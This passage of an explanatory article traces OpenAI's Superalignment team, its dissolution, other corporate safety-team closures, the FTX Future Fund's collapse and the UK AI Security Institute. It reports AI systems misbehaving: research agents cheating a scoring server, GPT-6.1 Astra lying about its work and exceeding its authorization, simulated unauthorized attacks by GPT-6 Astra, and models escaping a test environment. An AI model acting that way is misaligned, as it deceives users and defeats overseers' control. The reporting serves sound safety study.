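Encouragingly, larger student models copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. But students with much weaker supervisors often improved early in training and then got worse as they began to fit their supervisors' mistakes. Someone who knew the correct answers could have stopped training at the best point, but a real supervisor of a superhuman model would not know them.

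The weakest results came from reward modelling, the only one of the three tasks that is used in aligning chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, and they presented their methods as proofs of concept rather than methods to deploy.

They also explained why the experiment may make the approach look better than it is. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they could find it easier to copy a human supervisor's errors than GPT-4 found it to copy a small model's. Much of what GPT-4 knew about these tasks also came from text by people who could do them, but nobody will have written down superhuman answers for a future model to read. The experiment also didn't test students that had a reason to resist their training. Sutskever and Leike had noted in their announcement that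 current methods assume models cannot detect and undermine their supervision, and the experiment kept that assumption.

Also in December 2023, OpenAI and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman systems. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants, and graduate students could apply for fellowships. The topics included weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The sum was small for OpenAI, but unlike the team's compute, it would go to people the company could not reassign.

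### Ten months to dissolution

The team had already lost Sutskever, its patron, by the time the paper came out. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it, then publicly regretted it when most of the staff rebelled. Altman returned within days and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever formally remained an employee, but people familiar with the team told Kahn that he never came back to work and had no part in directing the team. Leike had to argue for compute without the only colleague with enough standing in the company to win such arguments.

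Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis, while another said it had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true if Sutskever's influence had limited the shortage without ending it. In that case, his loss of influence cannot fully explain the broken expectations.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike posted "I resigned" within hours. On 17 May he explained his decision on X. He wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but that he had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities and they had "finally reached a breaking point" (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He ended by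 urging OpenAI's employees to change its culture and said that he was counting on them (Goldman, 2024).

That week OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company, which makes this an absorption rather than a closure.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in their reply and agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They called for rigorous testing, strong security and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this as a shift toward testing the models then in development and away from theoretical work on much stronger future ones. Safety researchers reasonably disagree about that choice, since methods for systems that do not exist yet are hard to test. But OpenAI had founded the team on the opposite view, that current techniques would fail for superintelligence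 and that work on new ones had to start early.

Lawfare drew the harsher conclusion that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) describes the dissolution as less surprising, because Sutskever and Leike had led the programme and both had left. Their departures explain the timing well enough, but not why executives refused the team's requests for compute while Leike was still there. Those refusals are better evidence of the company's priorities than the dissolution is.

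Almost everything known about the refusals comes from anonymous sources. Kahn attributes this to an agreement that departing employees had to sign, which barred them from criticizing OpenAI or even mentioning the agreement. They risked losing equity they had already earned, so the people who knew most about the team had a strong financial motive to stay silent. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, was embarrassed by it and had never enforced it, and the company then changed its paperwork. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, so its own account of the team's compute is also missing.

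Staff outside the team also left. By August 2024, nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left, according to a headline in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI later formed and dissolved other safety teams, and in July 2026 it merged safety with research when its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

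### The research after the team

Weak-to-strong generalization was easy for others to take up. Burns and colleagues had published their code, and the experiment works with any pair of models, so it needs neither human raters nor a company's largest systems. Academic researchers soon adopted the name and the set-up. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount the two disagree. It also finds that too much training on weak labels does harm, as the OpenAI team had seen. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extends the approach from single answers to models that act over many steps, and it cites at least five other papers on the subject.

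The team's research continued most directly at Anthropic, which Leike joined after he resigned. He and Collin Burns were co-authors of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which removes the weak supervisor and trains a model on labels that it generates itself, chosen to be consistent with one another. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another author of the 2023 paper, returned to the weak-to-strong problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The study combines two parts of the Superalignment plan by giving this problem to automated alignment researchers.

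Two researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier research on a set of chatbot preferences, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem in parallel. Each had its own workspace and starting direction, and they shared their findings in a forum. After five days, 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000, they reached 0.97. These results are not comparable with those from 2023, because this study used much smaller models and different data.

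The agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, which encourages methods that fit one test, so their results on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved on coding. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was within the noise. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and skipped the weak teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but a plan that relies on automated researchers depends on people continuing to catch them.

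Anthropic followed this in August 2026 with an experiment in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures such as deception. The experiment applied the central idea of OpenAI's 2023 plan to a narrow problem with a single score. The accompanying paper cites Sutskever and Leike's announcement of that plan in discussing the prospect of automated alignment research. Judging by the shared people, methods and citations, Anthropic's work descends from that of the OpenAI team.

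The connection is looser at OpenAI. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who both co-wrote the 2023 paper, also helped write *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), which found that a weaker model could read a stronger one's written reasoning and catch it cheating. The weaker model monitors the stronger one rather than training it, so this work continues the team's problem more than its method. Manas Joglekar, another of the 2023 paper's twelve authors, led *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), in which OpenAI researchers trained models to admit in a separate report when they had broken their instructions. Both papers show that alignment work continued at OpenAI after it disbanded the team, but they do not show that the four-year programme continued.

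Other similar work has separate origins. Researchers had studied learning from unreliable labels for years, and Burns and colleagues describe their own problem as a special case of this. Germain Kolossov, Andrea Montanari and Pulkit Tandon developed a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision before the OpenAI paper appeared. Paul Christiano had proposed chains of gradually stronger models by 2018. The team's contribution was to turn the supervision of superhuman systems into a scored experiment that others could run and try to improve.

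### Where the twelve authors went

The 2023 paper lists twelve authors, who are only part of the team but give us a fixed group to track. The table counts published alignment research from January 2025 onward.

| Author | After the team | Alignment research since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | Yes, most recently 2026 |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Anthropic | Yes, 2026 |
| Collin Burns | Research with Anthropic staff; four days as a US official in 2026 | Yes, 2025 |
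| Bowen Baker | OpenAI | Yes, 2025 |
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | Yes, 2025 |
| Manas Joglekar | OpenAI | Yes, 2025 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | Unclear |
| Pavel Izmailov | New York University | Unclear |
| Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Wu | Not established | Unclear |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Investment firm | No |

Six of the twelve have published alignment research since the start of 2025, two of them in 2026. Others may have done such research without publishing it, since much of the work inside AI companies is never published. Three of the six are OpenAI staff and three worked with or for Anthropic, so the dissolution moved part of the group to a competitor without ending the group's research.

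Sutskever is hard to classify. He left to found Safe Superintelligence, and digidai (2026), in *OpenAI 2024-2025*, interprets the company's name as a rebuke to OpenAI. The company's declared purpose is both safety and building superintelligence, and outsiders cannot easily tell how it divides its effort between the two.

Aschenbrenner worked for the FTX Future Fund before joining OpenAI, and the Superalignment announcement lists him as a contributor. OpenAI dismissed him and Izmailov in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had only shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment, and that the company's real grievance was a memo in which he had warned the board about weak security against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

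In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that the US government would eventually run the effort to build superintelligence. The essays were widely read in technology and politics. He then started a firm of the same name that invests in companies likely to gain from AI's growth. It was managing more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

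## Other safety and ethics teams closed by AI companies

AI companies dissolved other safety teams both before and after Superalignment. OpenAI broke up two more by early 2026, and Google, Microsoft and Meta had earlier reorganized or dispersed ethics teams. The companies usually said the work would continue elsewhere, and in some cases it did.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment at OpenAI

On 23 October 2024, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI and that the company was disbanding the team he led, AGI Readiness. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the abilities of a person. The team advised OpenAI on how ready the company and the rest of the world were to handle increasingly powerful AI, according to Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns* (2024). The team's size is unclear.

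Brundage wrote that he had done what he set out to do at OpenAI, that his research would have more impact outside the company, and that he wanted to be less biased. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and that whether they were on track to be ready in time was a different question.

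In a public statement carried by NBC DFW, OpenAI praised Brundage's decision to do policy research outside industry. That decision does not explain why the team had to end, since OpenAI could have appointed a new head. Quartz reported that the team's economic researchers moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's chief economist, and that the other members went to other teams. OpenAI does not appear to have named anyone to take over the advice on readiness. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage, left soon afterward, citing his departure and the end of the team. Brundage later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

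Sam Altman announced OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in September 2024, on the day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in early 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the change and called it routine, but did not say where the staff had gone, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*.

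Whether this counts as the loss of a safety team depends on what the team did. A company spokesperson quoted by dev.ua described it as a support function that explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, and said that this work now happens across the company. If so, OpenAI lost a small communications group. Data Phoenix reports that the team also had to make sure the company's internal operations matched its mission of benefiting all of humanity. That would make the loss more serious, because it is hard for employees to check their own conduct. OpenAI has published too little about the team's work to show whether it was a safety team.

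### Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2020–2023

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI group, which studied bias and other harms from AI systems. In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on large language models or remove its employees' names. The paper argued that these models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text, and produce fluent writing that readers mistake for understanding. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had been searching her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files outside the company.

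Google kept the group and moved it into a new centre for responsible AI under Marian Croak, a vice president. In May 2021 the company said it would double its AI ethics staff to 200 researchers, but the researchers who remained had just seen what could happen to people who criticized its main technology. Gebru founded an independent institute, which some of her former colleagues joined.

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. It helped product teams turn the company's principles for responsible AI into designs. In October 2022 Microsoft transferred most of the team to other groups, leaving seven members. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the staff that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. He said the team was evolving rather than going away, because more of the work would happen inside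 product teams. Five months later Microsoft laid off the remaining seven during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. The company later reported that the number of employees working on responsible AI had grown from 350 to more than 400, over half of them full time. Former members of the closed team said the rules were not enough because product staff often did not know how to apply them, and that the team's job had been to show them how.

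Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team in November 2023, after job cuts and restructuring had already weakened it. The team had examined the company's AI systems for problems such as unfair treatment of some groups of users. Most members moved to the division building generative AI products, and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. It had broken up a separate Responsible Innovation team little more than a year earlier, in 2022.

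Meta's case is an absorption, in the sense used for Superalignment. Microsoft's began as an absorption and ended in layoffs. Google removed its team's leaders but kept the team, so a count of closures would not include it.

### Does spreading out the safety staff work?

Microsoft and Meta argued that safety and ethics specialists do more good working alongside the people who build products than in a separate team. OpenAI made a related argument when it merged its safety and research organizations in July 2026. It aimed to bring safety into model development earlier, according to 24matins' *Un départ stratégique secoue l’équipe sécurité d’OpenAI* (2026).

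Embedding safety staff among engineers has some merit. A separate team may first see a model when it is almost finished and most changes are hard to make. Someone who works beside the engineers can object to a training method on the day they propose it, and will know the system well enough to suggest an alternative. Embedding also avoids the problem that Microsoft's former staff described, where a central office writes rules that nobody knows how to use.

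The main objection to embedding specialists in product teams is that their pay and promotion may depend on a manager whose own success depends on launching products. Each specialist also sees only one product, so nobody may notice a danger that arises from several products together. Product teams have little use for research on AI systems that don't exist yet. For example, nobody at OpenAI visibly took over Superalignment's four-year programme.

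A company could test its own claim with records that it probably already has:

- how many people worked full time on safety before and after the change
- how early in each project they first reviewed it
- how often they asked for a change or a delay, and how often managers refused
- whether they could appeal to someone outside the product's chain of command.

If embedding works, reviews should happen earlier and managers should accept a larger share of specialists' requests, without a drop in the number of serious requests. The number matters because the share accepted could also rise if specialists gave up objecting.

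Data on actual harm would be better still. Large companies often reorganize one division at a time, so researchers with access could compare serious incidents in divisions that had already embedded their safety staff and divisions that had not. They would need to account for differences in monitoring, because a division that looks harder for incidents will find more.

The companies have released little of this information. Microsoft's staff numbers address the first item on the list, but Google's plan to double its staff came only months after it pushed out two of its best-known critics. The companies' defense is plausible for routine product reviews but much weaker for long-term research and advice that executives may not want to hear.

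### OpenAI's safety organization in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. Stan notes that OpenAI had already put its safety organization under a research leader once in the previous two years.

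The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The reported reason was "streamlining" before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Weeks before the reported closure, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still existed and had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

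The two accounts largely agree that senior staff each handle one kind of risk, and in both, nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether these people still form a team. Constantin's original article objected that no single team had a view of all the risks any more, but the later statement suggests that Jain, at least, was supposed to have one. One executive with many other duties may be a poor substitute for a dedicated team. We would need to know how the specialists work together to tell whether OpenAI absorbed Preparedness or only changed its management.

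OpenAI's decision process does not depend on that team alone. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, executives approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. Safety specialists can therefore formally advise on decisions but cannot veto them. OpenAI (2025) described the same group and committee in an update on its voluntary commitments, so both existed well before the changes of 2026.

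Some of the rules now also have legal force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to release a model whose remaining risks are too high, and serves as the safety framework that a California law requires. The state can seek fines from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. No comparable law backed the promise of computing power for Superalignment. However, OpenAI still decides which risks are acceptable.

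On 18 August, a day after the news about Preparedness, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It disclosed early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources toward safety.

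### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it was also more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had or hadn't done (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Jain said it also more often exceeded what OpenAI calls its "scope authorization", by continuing a task without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

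The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Jackson doubts that the decision was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems.

This is good evidence that people at OpenAI could still run safety tests and act on bad results after the company had dissolved or rearranged several safety teams. It is weaker evidence for embedding safety specialists in product teams, because the tests came from a specialized safety organization that Jain ran with its own staff, though it reported to a research executive. The case suggests that a safety function can continue after the loss of a named team if it has a fixed place in the release process. AGI Readiness, by contrast, gave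 advice, and OpenAI could release a model without it.

It is harder to judge how much authority the safety staff had. Jain explained the decision publicly, but it is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group made a formal recommendation or whether executives had wanted to release the model anyway. Safety and commercial interest also partly coincided, since customers do not want an assistant that lies about its work, and another incident after a summer of them would have been unusually damaging. Holding back a reliable, profitable model because it endangered outsiders would be a harder test of the safety staff's authority.

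The standard may also change with each release. OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. A company that checks only whether each model is worse than the last can stop safety from declining without ever making it adequate. On the day of the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute published simulated tests in which GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, for instance by inventing identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

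OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on these faults. Also on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI aspired to make this documentation a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument like those engineers use in aviation and nuclear power, but was still working on the framework.

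Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Competitors have reasons to exploit any delay, and OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its own models. Jackson wants governments to assess new models and decide whether companies may release them.

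## The FTX Future Fund and the loss of a funder

The FTX Future Fund was a grantmaker that opened in February 2022 and ended nine months later, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. It belonged to the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses, and Bankman-Fried provided most of its money. It funded work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The organizations it supported were independent or hosted by other institutions, so its end did not close them directly, but they lost a funder, and some had to repay money they had already spent.

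### Nine months of grants

The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*), and by 1 September it had awarded $160 million (Fortune, 2022). Some grants were to be paid in instalments over several years, and that autumn the FTX Foundation said it had given about $90 million through the fund. If the $160 million and $90 million figures are both right, the fund may have owed grantees around $70 million when it collapsed.

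To give money away this quickly, the fund let outsiders choose many of the grants. More than 100 "regrantors" each received a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. The staff checked their choices mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. An open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, of which the fund accepted 69. The staff also picked 25 mostly large grants themselves. The totals to June 2022, in rounded amounts, were:

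| Who chose the grants | All grants | AI grants |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168, worth $31 million | 60, worth $11 million |
| Staff, from the open call | 69, worth $27 million | 15, worth $5 million |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25, worth $73 million | 1, worth $5 million |
| Total | 262, worth $132 million | 76, worth $20 million |

AI received about 15% of the Future Fund's money, less than either biological risks or the effective altruism movement. Regrantors spent about a third of their money on AI, compared with only 7% for the grants that staff chose themselves. The 15% may understate the fund's support for AI safety, since grants for general community projects also paid for offices and websites that AI safety researchers used. Grants with AI safety as their stated purpose included $1.5 million to Cornell University and $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center (ARC),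 according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. FTX's largest involvement in AI was its $500 million investment in Anthropic, 25 times what the fund had given to AI projects by June.

### The collapse

In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk described a potential conflict of interest between FTX and a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of it. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's team had resigned the day before, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

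Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill signed the resignation letter. They wrote that they could no longer process grants, that they had "fundamental questions" about the businesses that had funded them, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. They offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity.

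At least three of the five went on to work on AI. Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, Balwit went to Anthropic, and MacAskill joined the Oxford nonprofit Forethought.

### Unpaid promises and demands for repayment

Korbinian Kettnaker started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 grant from the fund. The money had not arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source, and he left on 1 February, with his place on hold for the rest of the academic year. Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each.

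Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, the managers of its estate can sometimes recover payments it made before it failed and share the money among its creditors. This is called a clawback. Howcroft describes a window of 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, but the estate later sued over payments made as early as March 2022, eight months before the filing. US law allows a longer window for fraudulent transfers, which include payments meant to cheat creditors and some payments for which an insolvent company did not get equal value in return. A grant can qualify even if the recipient was honest and spent it as agreed.

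In February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month, and said it might sue those who refused. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him. Many of them planned to wait, although the estate had two years from the bankruptcy to file claims. During that time grantees could not be sure that any FTX money they had left was safe to spend.

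The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, the legal home of several effective altruism projects, including the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Its British and American charities paid the estate $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. They then decided to turn their projects, including ones that were working well, into independent organizations over one to two years, because the events of the previous year, including the loss of FTX as a funder, had made the drawbacks of centralization more obvious.

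The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) returned all its FTX funds. FTX's bankruptcy estate sought a subpoena for records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received at least $6.5 million from FTX, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). It is unclear how much the center repaid, if anything, but it was still operating in 2026.

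Small grantees were mostly at less risk of being sued. A comment under *Habryka's Quick takes* cites a court filing in which the FTX estate said that suing many of the smaller recipients of money passed on by Effective Ventures would have been uneconomical. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes its author's attempt to return the remaining fifth or so of a $33,000 grant. The legal duty to return it had lapsed in 2024, but the author felt it was wrong to keep stolen money and offered it to the estate, which never replied.

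### A grantee that shrank and a grantee that coped

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where many alignment researchers publish and discuss their work. FTX gave it about $4 million in 2022, mostly for these sites and a shared office. FTX also encouraged it to expand aggressively, and Lightcone bought a $16.5 million hotel in Berkeley to turn into a conference campus. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy. In a comment under the letter by Beckstead and colleagues, Lightcone said it had chosen a different lender for a property purchase, partly to avoid a long-term tie to FTX. But it still had to pay the mortgage after losing FTX, its most enthusiastic funder.

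By early 2023 Lightcone had run out of money. Its head, Oliver Habryka, offered the FTX estate about $700,000 of Lightcone's roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. The estate rejected the offer without making a counter-offer and sued for $5 million, including a $1 million property deposit that Lightcone said it had never owned. Habryka had ignored some of the estate's earlier messages on the advice of several lawyers, and later thought this was a mistake.

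Lightcone eventually settled for $1.7 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much AI safety work, and the organization behind his Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supplied the money as an advance. Tallinn expected to halve his donations to Lightcone until the withheld half reached $1.29 million, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Legal fees came to another 15% of what FTX had given.

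Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million during 2023. The collapse of FTX contributed to the drop, as did the loss of funding from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Habryka also spent most of his energy for a year on defending the lawsuit. He put off plans for an "FHI of the West", a proposed successor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, partly because a defendant in a large lawsuit was poorly suited to host it.

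Other donors provided emergency help case by case. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who had also made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, declined to give Lightcone money to repay FTX's creditors. The refusal is understandable, since the grant would have paid for no new work, but Lightcone had to find the money for the settlement elsewhere.

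ARC had a much easier time because it had spent little of its $1.25 million grant and other supporters were willing to fill the gap. It announced in *Funding from FTX* that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and set it aside. It returned the grant in 2024, less legal and administrative expenses. ARC called its decision particularly straightforward and acknowledged that the question was harder for organizations that had already spent the money and had poorer prospects of raising more. The timing of the collapse mattered as much as either grantee's choices, since ARC might have spent its grant too if FTX had failed a year later.

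Habryka argues that bankruptcy law should protect charities better, and says that some judges who had to rule against nonprofits have called for this. Another participant in the discussion objects that a charity got at least some work out of the donation, while the victims of the fraud got nothing. The same participant adds that if the law protected gifts made shortly before a bankruptcy, owners of failing companies would have an incentive to give away money they owed to creditors.

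FTX's customers eventually recovered far more than expected, although the estate valued their holdings at the low prices of November 2022. One reason was the sale of the Anthropic stake, which was worth more than $880 million according to Fortune (2025), or more than 30 times what Effective Ventures repaid. The clawbacks from AI safety groups must have made little difference to most customers, but they mattered greatly to a group as small as Lightcone.

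### How concentrated the funding is now

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough estimates of what it and other funders donate to AI safety:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
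| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, even though its giving more than doubles. The other funders together would give about $850 million, twice what Coefficient gave in 2025. Some money appears twice in the table because funders give to one another, and Coefficient's $1 billion covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is particularly uncertain because it had not published a list of its grants in this area by 1 November. Without it, Coefficient's share would be about 62%.

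Grantmakers that are counted separately can also share a donor. Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, is providing $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. But Coefficient now raises more from other donors. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes, more than double the previous year's amount, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

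In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Jack Lewars (2026) argues that whether another funder could take over if a grantee's main one left is a better test of concentration than market share. Many grantees would fail this test. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a single grant of $160 million, more than most other funders expect to give in the whole year. Lewars recalls that FTX's collapse did great harm even though FTX supplied a fairly small part of the money in effective altruism. He also reports sitting in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan, so dependence on Coefficient affects decisions even while its funding continues.

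Lewars concedes that having more funders makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because a harmful project needs only one optimistic backer. He thinks a handful of large funders who share information could avoid most of this danger. He has a stake in the question because he runs a firm that advises donors, but a few well-informed funders do seem safer than one or a hundred.

New donors have begun to make funding less concentrated, but contributions from AI company employees are still mostly forecasts. Lewars describes a potential windfall of more than $37 billion from AI wealth, but it is unclear how much will become grants, or when. Manifund does not list employees' gifts separately, and these may reach the field through advisers such as Longview.

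These fortunes also all depend on the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's staff hold much of their wealth in Anthropic, so a fall in the value of AI companies could cut several donors' giving at once. The donors may hesitate to fund work that would restrict the companies that made them rich. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees for its pooled fund. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity so that its AI policy grants do not depend on what those companies are worth.

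## The UK institute's change from safety to security

The British government began funding AI safety work in 2023. This funding depended on politicians rather than on money from the AI industry or a cryptocurrency exchange. The body the government set up has since operated under three prime ministers, changed its name three times and outlasted the department that housed it.

### From taskforce to institute

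In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, with £100 million in initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently urged AI developers to slow down, became its chair. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and made it a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, at the Bletchley Park summit in November.

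The institute's broad first mandate covered both safety and security, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. It would study the most advanced AI systems, open or restricted, so that progress did not surprise governments. At the launch, ministers promised to "explore all the risks", from social harms such as bias to the loss of human control, according to eWeek.

Labour won the July 2024 general election and kept the institute. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who had worked in the prime minister's office, stayed on as director.

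### The announcement of February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

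The government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to research how criminals might use AI. It would also work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

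The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic that had little to do with testing. The government wanted AI to improve public services and help the economy grow, and Anthropic hoped agencies would use its assistant, Claude. Ministers planned similar agreements with other leading AI companies. The government would therefore be seeking commercial help from some of the companies whose models its institute tested, which could make an unwelcome test result awkward for both sides.

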